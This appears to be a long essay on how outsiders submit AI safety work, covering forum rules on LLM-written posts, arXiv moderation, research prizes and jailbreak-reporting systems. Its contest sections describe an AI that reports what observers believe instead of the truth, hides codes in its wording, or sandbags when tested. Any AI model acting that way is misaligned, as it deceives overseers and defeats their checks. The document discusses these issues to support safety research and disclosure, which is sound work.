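| How the author produced the text | LLM output? |
|---|---|
| An LLM wrote all of it | Yes |
| An LLM wrote it and a person revised it | Yes |
| A person wrote it and an LLM revised it substantially | Yes |
| A person wrote it and an LLM revised it lightly | No |
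| A person wrote it, using facts or arguments found with an LLM's help | No, unless they copied whole phrases |
| Computer code | No |

Authors must put LLM output in a special block that names the model, or in a labelled collapsible section. The site runs an LLM-text detector on the rest of the post and automatically rejects the post if the score is too high. New users already faced this check, but the moderators extended it to established users, whose posts normally appear without review, and lowered the score that triggers rejection. New users may include labelled blocks, but a first post that consists mostly of them will probably be rejected.

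The moderators took their main argument from an earlier essay by the LessWrong user Tsvi. Readers want to know what the writer thinks as well as what the words mean. Tsvi argued that LLM text has no such thinking behind it, so nobody should present it as if a person had written it. The moderators accepted this conclusion whether or not LLMs can think, because the named author still hadn't produced the words. If a reader asks why the author is so confident about a claim, and the author replies that they didn't write that sentence and don't really believe it, the post has misled the reader. An LLM can cause this just by editing, because it adds qualifiers and swaps words in ways the author may not notice.

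This argument for treating text as testimony is strong for unsolicited theories. A reviewer who finds a gap in the engineer's proposal needs to ask what the engineer meant, and the answer is useful only if the engineer meant something. But the rule covers only the wording, not the origin of the ideas. The engineer could get an entire theory from a chatbot, write it up in their own words and comply, so moderators would still have to catch it by reading it. One commenter on the policy said they cared far more about whether an LLM had supplied the facts and arguments than about who had chosen the words. Another replied that relying on an LLM in this way was ordinary bad research, much like careless use of Google.

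The new blocks were also hard to distinguish from ordinary text because they differed mainly in font, and several readers couldn't tell where one ended. One reader almost complained that the announcement had broken its own rule, then noticed that its LLM-written passage was in a block. The moderators had kept the design subtle because they feared that authors would avoid a conspicuous label.

### Nanda's objection

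Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, often dictates a rough draft, gives the recording to Google's Gemini with samples of earlier writing, and then edits the result. He thought the new definition would cover four popular posts written with substantial LLM help. He expected readers to take the label as a sign that the text was worthless, and he would have broken the rule or published elsewhere rather than use it. He proposed that authors choose from a range of tags showing how much an LLM had contributed, or declare that they stood by the content as if they had written it themselves.

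A moderator answered that a tag saying "50% AI-written" wouldn't help because LessWrong posts often report the author's own reactions, such as surprise at a result, and a reader couldn't tell which reactions the LLM had invented. The moderators also didn't trust authors to judge whether they really stood by a text. They had seen new users vouch for very poor posts, and respected users get it wrong too, though less often. Nanda asked why the policy mattered if the moderators didn't trust the user, since they would need another way to judge quality anyway.

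The two sides were closer than they had first seemed. Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, said that transcribing speech was a different use of LLMs that he hadn't considered when thinking about the policy. He said it needed no label if the later editing was light. All four of Nanda's posts had scored 0.0 on the detector. The moderators also offered to check heavily edited drafts before publication and to exempt authors who could vouch for them. Nanda was reasonably happy with a rule covering text "written or dictated by a human".

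That settled Nanda's case, but it showed that the written definition was broader than the rule the moderators meant to enforce. An established researcher could get a clarification by arguing with them in the comments, but a newcomer with the same working method would have only the published text, and would probably either label a good post or not submit it.

### Does the rule keep out good work?

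Some users thought the rule would keep valuable research off the site. One argued that anyone using LLMs to automate alignment research would have to produce good work and then persuade people to read it despite the label, when good work should be enough. A moderator replied that the models of the time couldn't do useful alignment research on their own, and that the rejected posts showed what the site would look like if it allowed unmarked LLM text. The moderator added that if automated research became good, the moderators would have to rethink much more than this policy. This reply depends on what models can do, so it needs checking again as they improve.

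The same critic counted 507 accepted posts in the site's records for February 2026. Over the previous six months, moderators had applied the LLM rule by hand only about 12 times. The detector made the vast majority of such rejections, so its error rate is important. If it wrongly flagged one in a hundred human-written posts, it would block about five legitimate posts a month at that volume. Established authors would notice and complain, but a newcomer might assume that the site had no interest in their ideas.

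People writing in a second language particularly object to these rules. One, with a good score on a standard English test, said that their ideas were entirely their own but that they needed an LLM to check grammar and technical terms. The moderators make no exceptions for language or disability, because they would have to investigate each author's reasons for using an LLM, and because the prose is often unpleasant to read regardless of those reasons. They conceded that this was sad for people whom LLMs had helped. The 2026 definition does allow light corrections. *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* suggests that readers now forgive broken English more readily than chatbot English.

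A user called Dagon objected more broadly that moderators want to know how good a post is, so they should measure that directly. To show how useful LLMs could be, Dagon had Claude Opus 4.6 write a shorter version of the argument and approved it after a quick look. Raemon found it nearly empty compared with Dagon's own comment. The moderators say authors make the same mistake when they vouch for LLM writing. After reading the text more closely, Dagon agreed with Raemon and accepted heavy LLM use as a tolerable sign of low quality, at least for the time being.

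A fixed quality standard would create another problem. LessWrong has long published modest work by students, partly because feedback helps them improve. A commenter pointed out that generated posts could soon reach the same standard, while feedback on them would teach nobody. The commenter suggested raising the standard for everyone and giving students a separate channel. Moderators would then need to identify students, and the easiest way is by affiliation, which would exclude people like the engineer.

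### Labels on the EA Forum

The EA Forum tries to let readers decide. Its moderators rejected a ban on LLM text because some writers find LLMs very helpful and some readers don't mind. They also thought votes alone wouldn't work, because a generated post can look worth reading until someone has spent time on it and found only a couple of bullet points' worth of ideas.

At first the moderators asked authors to disclose LLM use at the top of a post. But people who had used an LLM only for research, or not at all, added needless disclosures. Others published low-effort generated posts that opened with an assurance that the author had substantially edited and endorsed them. The moderators had been checking posts privately with Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, and found it very accurate.

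On July 3, 2026, the moderators replaced self-disclosure of AI writing with automatic labels. Depending on its Pangram score, a post gets no label or one saying that it is partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written. The moderators used broad bands to avoid relying on exact scores, and set the boundaries so that some posts with a little AI writing would get no label. An author who disagrees with a label can email the moderators or report their own post.

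LessWrong rejects posts whose unlabelled text gets a high AI-detector score, while the EA Forum only labels them. A detector's mistake therefore does less damage on the EA Forum, where readers can ignore the label, but bad posts stay up too. In *Wholly AI-generated posts should not be allowed on the EA Forum*, a daily reader asked the site to delete posts that Pangram had flagged, or at least show the flag in the full list of posts so that people could skip them. The reader also suspected that bots were opening accounts and posting without human involvement.

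Authors on the EA Forum can see their post's AI label before they publish, because Pangram scores each saved draft within seconds. This gives them time to dispute a mistaken label, but someone with an AI-generated theory could also keep revising until the label disappeared.

### Getting onto the Alignment Forum

Members of the Alignment Forum can post there directly, and their posts also appear on LessWrong. Everyone else posts on LessWrong, where a member or administrator may promote the post to the Alignment Forum. An outsider therefore has to get past LessWrong's moderators and then be noticed by a member or administrator.

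Users have complained that the criteria for membership are opaque. No fixed number of accepted posts or karma score guarantees admission. Discretion helps keep out people who would game a published threshold, but it also favours authors whose names the members already know. During LessWrong's 2023 debate on moderation, a user proposed a second section of the Alignment Forum with LessWrong's lower entry standard. Newcomers would get a more professional-looking place for their work, and researchers could keep reading only the stricter section.

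### Endorsement and moderation at arXiv

If the engineer turns the theory into a paper and tries arXiv, the first obstacle is endorsement, in which an established author in the field vouches for a newcomer. First-time authors with an email address from a university or other reputable institution used to be exempt, but the science journalist Nicola Jones (2026) reports that arXiv ended the exemption on January 21, 2026, to reduce fraudulent submissions. Authors now need an endorsement unless they have already posted in the same section. The mathematics section still endorses some people automatically, but according to *Math Endorsement* they must have both an institutional address and an earlier paper with a co-author on arXiv.

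The formal requirement has not changed for the engineer, who never had an institutional address. But newcomers from universities now need endorsers too. They can usually ask a supervisor or colleague, while the engineer has to write to strangers, who are getting more of these requests.

arXiv asks endorsers to know the author or look at the paper, and to refuse anyone unfamiliar with the basic facts of the field, but they don't have to check that the paper is correct. Even these checks take time, so endorsers have made their own rules. Monperrus, who blames generative AI for some of the increase in requests, has a three-step procedure whose first step is to ask for a verified LinkedIn profile, which confirms who the author is but is unrelated to the theory. One astronomer refuses everybody, saying there are too many requests to sort through. An outsider's chances therefore depend partly on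 which endorser they ask.

In an *Open Letter* (2026), an independent researcher argued that arXiv's endorsement system disadvantages people without institutional connections. The researcher proposed a provisional route that would let arXiv's own reviewers decide, and asked for a disability accommodation. arXiv replied that it could not make exceptions. Making them would require arXiv's staff, like LessWrong's moderators, to investigate individual circumstances. LessWrong's staff do read a newcomer's first post, whereas nobody at arXiv has to look at a paper until its author has found an endorser.

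An endorsed paper goes to arXiv's moderators, volunteers with doctorates or equivalent degrees in their subjects, who can decline it for lack of originality, significance or scholarly form. Since late 2025 they have also required review articles and position papers in computer science to include proof that a journal or conference has accepted them after peer review. The Decoder reports that LLMs had made such papers easy to mass-produce, and that arXiv regarded many of the reviews as little more than annotated bibliographies. The rule is a serious barrier for alignment theories, because a paper that argues for an approach without new experiments or proofs may well count as a position paper.

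arXiv allows authors to use LLMs if they report it and take responsibility for the result. In 2026 it clarified that it could suspend people for a year for submitting unchecked LLM output. According to CERN Courier (2026), the evidence must be incontrovertible, such as citations to papers that don't exist or a leftover note telling the author to fill in the real numbers. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, as saying that after a suspension, authors must get their papers through peer review before submitting them to arXiv. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier that this requirement applies in some cases and typically ends after three papers. The rule catches carelessness more reliably than bad ideas, because it doesn't penalize a worthless theory whose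 author has checked every reference.

These measures haven't kept the volume down. arXiv received a record 40,363 submissions in September 2026, up from 20,569 two years earlier, according to Boboris (2026) in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. Those submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five. Submissions to the AI section grew more than sixfold over the same two years, according to Avasthi (2026) in *arXiv Is Killing Itself So AI Doesn't Have To*. arXiv doesn't give a matching count of rejections, but Sigurðsson says the rejection rate has risen and the number of papers held for closer review has risen faster.

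On October 1, 2026 arXiv limited every author to two new submissions a month and three under consideration at once. Rejected papers count towards the limit. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools. Avasthi objects that it ties the pace of published science to how much time volunteers have, when researchers using AI can now get from a question to a result in days. Unlike endorsement, the cap applies equally to professors and amateurs, and it hardly affects someone with a single theory. It mostly restrains people who submit a lot, which may give moderators more time for everyone else.

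If arXiv's moderators decline the engineer's paper, they won't provide a review or suggest improvements. The engineer can appeal, but arXiv may not consider the appeal until a conventional journal accepts the paper. arXiv doesn't publish a list of declined papers where others could notice a mistake.

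## Prizes and open calls that ask outsiders for specific work

An organisation that wants help with a particular problem can announce it, say what a good answer must do, and offer money for one, whereas forums and preprint servers have to deal with whatever people submit. Entries to such a contest are more likely to be useful, because entrants know what the judges want. Each entry also takes less work to judge, since answers to the same question often fail for the same reason. The organiser sets the deadline, so it can reserve the judges' time in advance.

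Prize money attracts people who would otherwise have sent nothing, and a badly chosen question can bring in hundreds of careful answers that nobody needs.

### The latent-knowledge contest

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, ran a contest in January and February 2022 on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting an AI to tell people what it knows. In ARC's standard example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. Suppose it predicts that a thief will take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. Anyone watching the video would think the diamond was safe. The problem is how developers could train the AI to say that it isn't.

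People supply the answers used in training, so the AI can score well by translating what it knows into plain answers, or by working out what a person watching the video would believe and saying that. The two methods give the same answers whenever the people are right, so the training data can't separate them. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that the AI then has no reason to prefer the truth to what its questioner thinks is true. Training may favour simulating the person if that takes less computation.

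*Prizes for ELK proposals*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), asked entrants to propose a training method that survived every counterexample ARC had already described. Nobody could test an entry on the advanced AI it was meant for, so ARC set a standard that judges could apply by argument. A proposal earned at least $5,000 if a judge needed a new counterexample to defeat it. The top prize of $50,000 was for a proposal that ARC hadn't considered and that either seemed sufficiently promising or required a new idea to defeat.

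Some entrants suggested rewarding the AI for giving varied answers, because an AI that simulates a person gives the same answer whether the diamond is there or only appears to be. But the AI could get the reward by choosing at random among the situations that fit the video. ARC had already listed this counterexample, so it gave the best such proposal an honourable mention, worth $1,000.

Others suggested rewarding answers that helped a second AI with some task, since true answers should be useful. The first AI could cheat by hiding a code in its choice of words, and proposals with this weakness also got only honourable mentions. Some entrants prevented this, for instance by allowing only a small set of possible answers. ARC could defeat these versions only by supposing that the AI could hide information in claims people couldn't check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon.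 ARC considered this a substantial extra assumption, so it awarded them prizes.

ARC received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 through 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions. Nobody won $50,000. Several entries contained ideas or counterexamples that were new to ARC, but most explored approaches it had already considered. That was disappointing for a search for new ideas, but it made the entries easier to sort. ARC grouped the proposals by the counterexamples that broke them, and one public post covered about 90% of the entries.

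The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also wanted to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing. It is hard to tell whether newcomers did well, because the published results give names and amounts but little about backgrounds. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that 8 of the first 25 entrants won money, including Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, and P, who asked to remain anonymous. ARC would also have paid Holden Karnofsky $15,000, but he was ineligible because he was on its board. Karnofsky had almost no formal technical education and estimated that he had spent 20 to 30 hours on the contest. He had also talked at length with the head of ARC over the years, which few newcomers could do. He wasn't excited about his proposals as progress on alignment, but he thought he now understood the problem well enough to nitpick.

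ARC admitted that its standards had shifted slightly between the two halves of the contest and that it had no doubt made plenty of mistakes, which it didn't have time to correct. One came to light in the comments, when an entrant argued that ARC had no counterexample to a proposal that had received only an honourable mention. After several long exchanges, the judge realised they had been looking at a different submission by the same person. The judge then agreed that the approach was more promising than the ones a hidden code could defeat, and sketched an objection that wasn't yet a formal counterexample. The entrant had already won a prize for another proposal and was confident enough to keep arguing, but someone less confident might have accepted the verdict.

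The winning proposals don't seem to have led to a solution. After the contest, Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) put the chance of solving the whole problem at perhaps one in three. ARC later published a paper on formalizing the presumption of independence, which it called central to its approach to ELK, but the paper has no obvious link to a winning entry.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

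Larger language models usually do better than smaller ones. NYU's *Announcing The Inverse Scaling Prize* asked for important tasks on which larger models do worse, a pattern called inverse scaling. The organisers thought such tasks might expose cases where training encourages behaviour people don't want. They offered a grand prize of $100,000 and another $150,000 in smaller prizes.

These entries were easier to check than ARC's. Each entrant supplied a set of questions, and the organisers tested models of increasing size on them to see whether the scores fell. Judges still had to decide whether the task mattered, but they didn't have to trust the entrant's reasoning or credentials.

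The first round closed in August 2022 with 43 submissions, and *Inverse Scaling Prize* announced four third prizes. Entrants received reviewers' comments and graphs of how the organisers' private models had performed, to help them improve their work for the second round. By the end of October the contest had received more than 80 different submissions. The organisers awarded 11 third prizes of $5,000 each in total and no second or grand prize, so they paid out $55,000 of the $250,000 on offer. According to *Inverse Scaling Prize second round winners*, they hadn't found the "robust, major long-term-relevant problems" that would have justified the top award.

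One of the winning tasks, hindsight neglect, came from an entrant who used the name The Floating Droid. Each question describes a bet and how it turned out, then asks whether the person was right to take it. The prompt starts with ten worked examples in which the good bets happen to win and the bad ones lose. The final question is about a bad bet that won or a good one that lost. Larger models were more likely to copy the pattern in the examples and judge the bet by its outcome.

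Several of these trends did not hold in later models. Google's largest PaLM model was trained with nearly five times as much computation as the largest model in the contest. On six of the 11 winning tasks, performance fell with size at first but rose again with the largest PaLM model. It kept falling on four tasks and rose throughout on the remaining one. In 2023, GPT-4 reversed the trend on hindsight neglect.

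One of the prize's organisers objected to an early version of the PaLM comparison. The researchers had added a worked example to some tasks that originally had none, which was probably a large hint. They had also removed some of the misleading examples that caused the effect in another task. They revised their paper in response, and the figures above come from that version.

The contest's judges correctly identified tasks on which the models of 2022 got worse with size, but most of those trends didn't continue. A commenter on LessWrong thought it incredibly implausible that the trends in the first four winning tasks would all continue forever, because the tasks showed a lack of ability rather than a failure of alignment. The decision to withhold the larger prizes looks sensible in retrospect.

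The winning tasks were still useful for research. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) used them, along with examples from other papers, to identify four possible causes of worse performance in larger models. One is that a model repeats memorised text instead of following the instructions in the prompt. Another is that the worked examples in the prompt are correct but misleading, as in the hindsight neglect task. The tasks also showed that extending a trend from smaller models can mispredict a larger model's behaviour.

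### OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b challenge

On August 5, 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, a model that anyone can download and run. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) also announced a $500,000 challenge asking the public to find previously unreported safety problems. Entrants' findings could help people use the model more safely and improve later models, but OpenAI couldn't take back the copies people had already downloaded. Weedon's *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'* (2025) also discusses the challenge in the context of rapid product releases.

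Under the rules in *Red‑Teaming Challenge* (Sculley, Marks and Howard, 2025), teams had three weeks to submit up to five findings, with files that let others reproduce them. Suggested topics included deception, sabotage and sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during a test. Entrants could examine the model's internal workings but couldn't retrain it. The seven listed judges included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception.

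Judges scored each finding from 0 to 10 on the severity of the harm, how many people it could affect, novelty, reproducibility and the quality of the method. They also graded the clarity of the report and could give credit for code. Entrants can see from a rubric this detailed what to work on, but it rewards research skills as well as important discoveries. The example below scores two invented findings using the rubric's levels and assumes that the five scores are added together.

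| | Severity | Breadth | Novelty | Reproducibility | Method | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user stumbles on a serious new flaw | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 16 |
| A research team studies a variation on a milder, known flaw | 2 | 5 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 28 |

The team's entry would be much easier to verify, but the user's might be more important. To encourage both kinds of entry, an organiser could score a flaw's importance separately from how easy it is to verify, and have staff try to reproduce the most serious flaws.

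More than 600 submissions came in. The timetable gave the judges 16 days, though this could change with the number of entries. If one judge spent half an hour on each submission, reading them all would take 300 hours, or about 43 hours for each of the seven judges. That leaves little time to rerun up to five findings per team.

The winners whose backgrounds are easy to find already worked in the field. Holistic AI (2025), a company that sells AI governance software, won $50,000 with a team from University College London for work on failures that appear when a model acts as an agent. MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025) reports the success of a team led by a junior member of the Munich Center for Machine Learning. But companies and universities are more likely than hobbyists to announce their success, so these examples don't show what share of the winners were newcomers.

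Nils Durner, a blogger who received an honourable mention, quotes the jury's praise in *Kaggle OpenAI Red-Teaming Challenge* for "particularly interesting work in evaluation-aware sandbagging", in which models perform differently when they appear to be under test. Durner later found that a chart elsewhere in the submission used the wrong baseline, which had reversed the direction of a change. The results also varied so much between hosting companies and between runs that Durner found it hard to conclude anything definite about the model. The award may still have been right, since the jury had praised a different part of the work, but the error shows why findings that receive awards need checking before anyone builds on them.

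OpenAI promised to publish a report and an open dataset based on validated findings from the gpt-oss challenge. More than a year later, neither is easy to find. Durner's *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* describes a closing workshop where 15 teams presented their research, and teams posted their own reports on Kaggle, the competition site that hosted the challenge. Without the dataset, readers have to work out for themselves which findings hold up.

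| | Latent knowledge | Inverse Scaling | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries | 197 | Over 80 | Over 600 |
| Cash awards | 56, including honourable mentions | 11 | 10 |
| Money awarded | $274,000 | $55,000 | $500,000 |
| Awards as a share of entries | 28% | Under 14% | Under 2% |

The percentages don't show which contest attracted the best work. ARC paid for every proposal that met its standard, while OpenAI had a fixed number of prizes, so the 11th-best entry could have been excellent and still won no money.

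### What the organiser's question leaves out

A contest can produce good answers only to the question its organisers set. ARC required a method that would work in the worst case, and it said it would hold proposals that relied only on a model's behaviour to a higher standard. One commenter on the results argued that insisting on a solution for every possible model "locks out the most promising directions". Xu thought ARC should keep to the full problem until it found a fundamental reason why no solution could exist. That is a reasonable research strategy, but someone with a good method for realistic cases would have had little chance of a prize.

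In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, whose instructions ranged from a general request to make an AI behave badly to a detailed list of risks. They concluded that instructions limit which harms an exercise can reveal. They then made 45 versions of five real sets of instructions and gave them to an AI attacker, which made 22,500 attacks on five models. Very broad and very specific instructions produced more successful attacks than those in between. More attacks succeeded when the instructions included examples, and fewer when they explicitly defined the harm. Human contestants may respond differently, and a successful attack may reveal nothing new, so the experiment doesn't show which wording would bring organisers the most valuable reports.

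Organisers have tried to stop people from reading too much into their choices. ARC said that failing to win a prize wasn't a consistent signal of a proposal's value. After an essay contest about AI, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy warned researchers not to treat the winning essays as a guide to the best topics. These warnings are fair, but people will remember the winners much more easily than the warnings.

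Judging also takes time that experts could spend on their own research. The AI Alignment Prize, which ran from 2017 to 2019, received 40, 37, 12 and then 10 entries in successive rounds. According to LessWrong, its problems included low prestige and the demands on the organisers' time. Even a small prize can create a lot of work. In spring 2026 the African Trust & Safety LLM Challenge offered $5,000 through Zindi, a data-science competition site. meganomaly (2026), in *Final Scores Are Live*, reports 42,329 attacks from 320 participants. The final scores came out almost six weeks after the deadline. The organisers also used the entries to build a test set for models, with work from 307 contributors. A test set can include any number of valid attacks, so entrants who didn't win a prize could still contribute something useful.

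Entrants who lose often want to know why. ARC offered to answer questions and send brief verdicts on rough outlines, if it had time. In a comment on *Prizes for ELK proposals*, one person reported that ARC thought its existing counterexamples broadly covered two of their ideas, and posted both ideas publicly to ask for an explanation. Explaining the problems with each of 197 proposals would have taken a lot of time. ARC's post on common approaches and their flaws was a good compromise. Most entrants could look up the objection to their own idea, and anyone could read the post before trying the same idea again.

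### Choosing people instead of results

Unlike prize judges, reviewers for training programmes and small grants have to predict what someone will do, using an application, past work, references or perhaps a short test project. MATS, an AI safety training programme, pairs participants with experienced researchers for several months. Some charitable funds pay independent researchers to carry out their own projects.

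A mentored programme suits people who have ability but no finished result. A mentor can help a participant replace a bad idea with a better one, which a contest judge has no time to do. The programme also spares applicants some unpaid work. If each of ARC's 197 proposals took ten hours, entrants spent almost 2,000 hours on them, and more than 70% of the proposals earned nothing. A programme or grant pays people before anyone knows whether the research will succeed, so the funder bears more of the risk.

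Contests have an advantage for amateurs without contacts. P and The Floating Droid could win money without giving their names because the judges could assess the work itself. A mentor choosing someone to supervise for months will reasonably want to know more, but references and past research favour people who have already found a way into the field.

Wrongful rejections are also harder to detect when reviewers choose people instead of proposals. ARC encouraged entrants to post their proposals, so other researchers could look for good ideas that the judges had missed. But an applicant whom a programme rejects may never do the research. A low acceptance rate shows that places are scarce, but not that the reviewers chose well. To check, a programme could compare the later work of applicants who narrowly missed a place with that of participants who narrowly got one. Even then, if the participants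 did better work, the reason might be the training and not the reviewers' judgement.

Some contests also help organisations recruit. Gray Swan (2025), an AI security company, ran a public attack contest with the UK AI Security Institute that offered fast-tracked job interviews to the ten best performers. The contest results gave interviewers evidence of an outsider's skill that didn't depend on a degree or a reference.

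## Where a flaw report goes and what protects the person who sends it

Unlike a contest entrant, someone who finds a flaw outside a contest has to work out alone where to send the report and what to include, and may have broken a company's rules just by looking for the flaw. Suppose a freelance translator who tests chatbots in the evenings finds a jailbreak that works on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The translator wants all three companies to fix it but doesn't know anyone at any of them.

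AI researchers who find flaws like this have repeatedly asked Longpre and colleagues where to report them. The answer was often several places, each with its own form and rules. The team's June 2026 study, *FLARE-AI*, compares 12 reporting systems and proposes a new one. Four of the 12 belong to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The rest include public databases of AI failures and bodies that handle flaws in all kinds of software, such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. The team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including AI developers, bounty platforms and universities.

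The study identified five recurring problems. People can't find the right channel, can't tell what it accepts, and fill in forms that omit details reviewers need. Recipients rarely pass reports on. Hardly any system has instructions for handling evidence that is illegal to possess.

### Finding the right recipient

Many of the AI researchers hadn't heard of OpenAI's or Anthropic's reporting channels, and even fewer knew about coordinators such as CERT/CC. Once the translator finds a channel, they still have to find out whether it accepts jailbreaks. OpenAI's (2025) policy on security vulnerabilities excludes jailbreaks and directs people to separate safety channels. Google divides prompt attacks into four categories but accepts only three of them in its vulnerability programme. One company might therefore accept the translator's finding while another sends it elsewhere.

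Smaller companies can be harder to reach. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the disclosure policies of companies that sell AI products. They found no reporting channel for 96 of them, not even an email address for security problems, though they may have missed some. Another seven explicitly refused reports about AI, including Tripadvisor, which ruled out reports of attacks on its AI systems. If the jailbreak also works on a travel site's assistant, the translator may have no way to report it there.

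Someone who discovers that an image generator produces child sexual abuse material may commit a crime by keeping or sending the evidence. Of the 12 systems, only the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, gave guidance on this.

### Short forms and long forms

The forms also vary in length. OpenAI's security form, hosted by the bounty platform Bugcrowd, has seven fields. The form for MITRE ATLAS, the non-profit MITRE Corporation's collection of attacks on AI systems, has 53.

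| Reporting system | Accepts reports about | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security form | OpenAI | 4 | 7 | No |
| Anthropic security form | Anthropic | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| Google AI vulnerability form | Google | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |
| AI Incident Database | Any system | 7 | 19 | Yes |
| CERT/CC | Any system | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | Any system | 18–20 | 28–45 | No |
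| MITRE ATLAS | Any system | 15 | 53 | No |

Of the 12 systems, only the three marked "Yes" allow anonymous reports. Anonymity matters to people who fear losing their account for reporting a flaw, but a company can't ask an anonymous sender for a missing detail.

Security researchers told the FLARE-AI team that long forms would discourage reporting. The people who receive reports wanted enough information to reproduce a flaw, judge its urgency and send it to the right team. They also said it was critical to know whether the sender had already published the flaw or was about to, but only CERT/CC and Google ask about this. Other questions are hard for outsiders to answer. Academics pointed out that someone using a closed model usually can't tell whether its training data or its hidden instructions caused a problem.

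Neither a short nor a long report form is obviously better. In an invented example, a hundred people find flaws. With a short form, 60 of them finish and reviewers can reproduce 20% of the reports, which gives 12 usable ones. With a long form, only 20 finish but reviewers can reproduce 70%, which gives 14 usable reports from a third as many submissions. If only 10 people finish the long form, it gives 7. Amateurs are probably more likely to give up, because they are less likely to know the technical terms.

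FLARE-AI tries to get the benefits of both. It opens with three yes/no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intentions use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic?

If the reporter answers yes to the last question, the normal process stops and the form shows guidance on which authorities to contact. The other two answers determine which questions come next. If the translator's jailbreak hasn't hurt anyone but could help a criminal, it counts as a vulnerability, and the translator gets questions about possible attackers. Someone reporting that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice by accident wouldn't see those questions.

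A flaw report requires only six fields: an identifier for the sender, the system affected, the type of flaw, a description, its impact and the time. Contact details are optional. People who know more can fill in up to 30 fields, and those who don't can often choose "unknown". The designers changed a heading from "policy violations" to "potential policy violations" because the original sounded as if the sender was admitting to wrongdoing.

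Security researchers tested early versions of FLARE-AI by reporting real flaws they had found before. The team then fixed the confusing terms and missing options that these sessions revealed. The design is sensible, but there is no evidence yet that it leads more people to report flaws or helps reviewers work faster. The team left measuring both to future research.

### One report, many recipients

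Once the translator has named the affected models, FLARE-AI suggests developers, security agencies and databases to notify. The translator chooses among them, and the software sends each one a machine-readable report. CERT/CC, MITRE and the AI model hosting company Hugging Face worked with the team on this feature. People who would rather contact recipients themselves can download the report. FLARE-AI doesn't keep a central store of reports, since a collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers.

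This saves the sender's time but not the recipients'. If a worthless report takes half an hour to dismiss, sending it to ten organisations wastes five hours. The security researchers also worried about a flood of reports that differ only slightly in their prompts, and suggested using software to recognise reports with similar meanings.

A good report is less likely to be wrongly rejected if several people read it. If three reviewers each had a 20% chance of rejecting it, and their mistakes were independent, all three would reject it less than 1% of the time. Real reviewers often share blind spots, so the actual benefit would be smaller.

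The translator wouldn't need to report the flaw to every developer if developers shared reports with each other. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when a flaw could plausibly affect both companies' models. A company gains little commercially from helping a rival fix its product.

AI companies do share some information about flaws through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. They can use what they receive only for safety and security. The forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have shared vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, but it gives no numbers and doesn't mention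 whether any of the material came from outsiders.

The agreement is also deliberately narrow. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), it concentrates on the most serious risks distinctive to advanced AI. A jailbreak that unlocked help with biological weapons would fit, but a flaw that made several chatbots give worse medical advice in Portuguese probably wouldn't. The translator can't check whether one company has warned the others, so it is still safest to tell all three.

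The Forum says companies hesitate to share because they fear regulatory penalties, competitive harm and legal liability. It warns that if sharing a problem triggers a duty to report it to the government, companies will share less. The Forum represents companies that would have to follow such rules, but the incentive it describes is real.

Industry groups are planning further cooperation. In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance announced a Shared AI Findings Exchange (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). Three months later the Forum proposed a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale is based on how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do, how broadly it applies and how easy it is to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). With a shared scale, all three companies could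 at least give the translator's finding the same priority.

### Keeping quiet until there is a fix

Under coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw tells the affected developer first and publishes later, on agreed terms. In computer security, the finder usually keeps the details confidential for 90 days. Developers have good reason to want a similar delay for jailbreaks, because anyone who reads a working one can try it immediately.

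OpenAI asks people who report security vulnerabilities to keep the details private while it works on a fix. It aims to acknowledge reports within three business days, but it doesn't set a deadline for the fix and discusses a publication date only after the fix is in place. When OpenAI finds flaws in other companies' software, however, it reserves the right to publish if the other company is unlikely to act or hasn't been diligent. Outsiders who report to OpenAI could reasonably ask for the same right. Research on ordinary software suggests that this would help, since disclosure by outsiders has greatly sped up companies' fixes.

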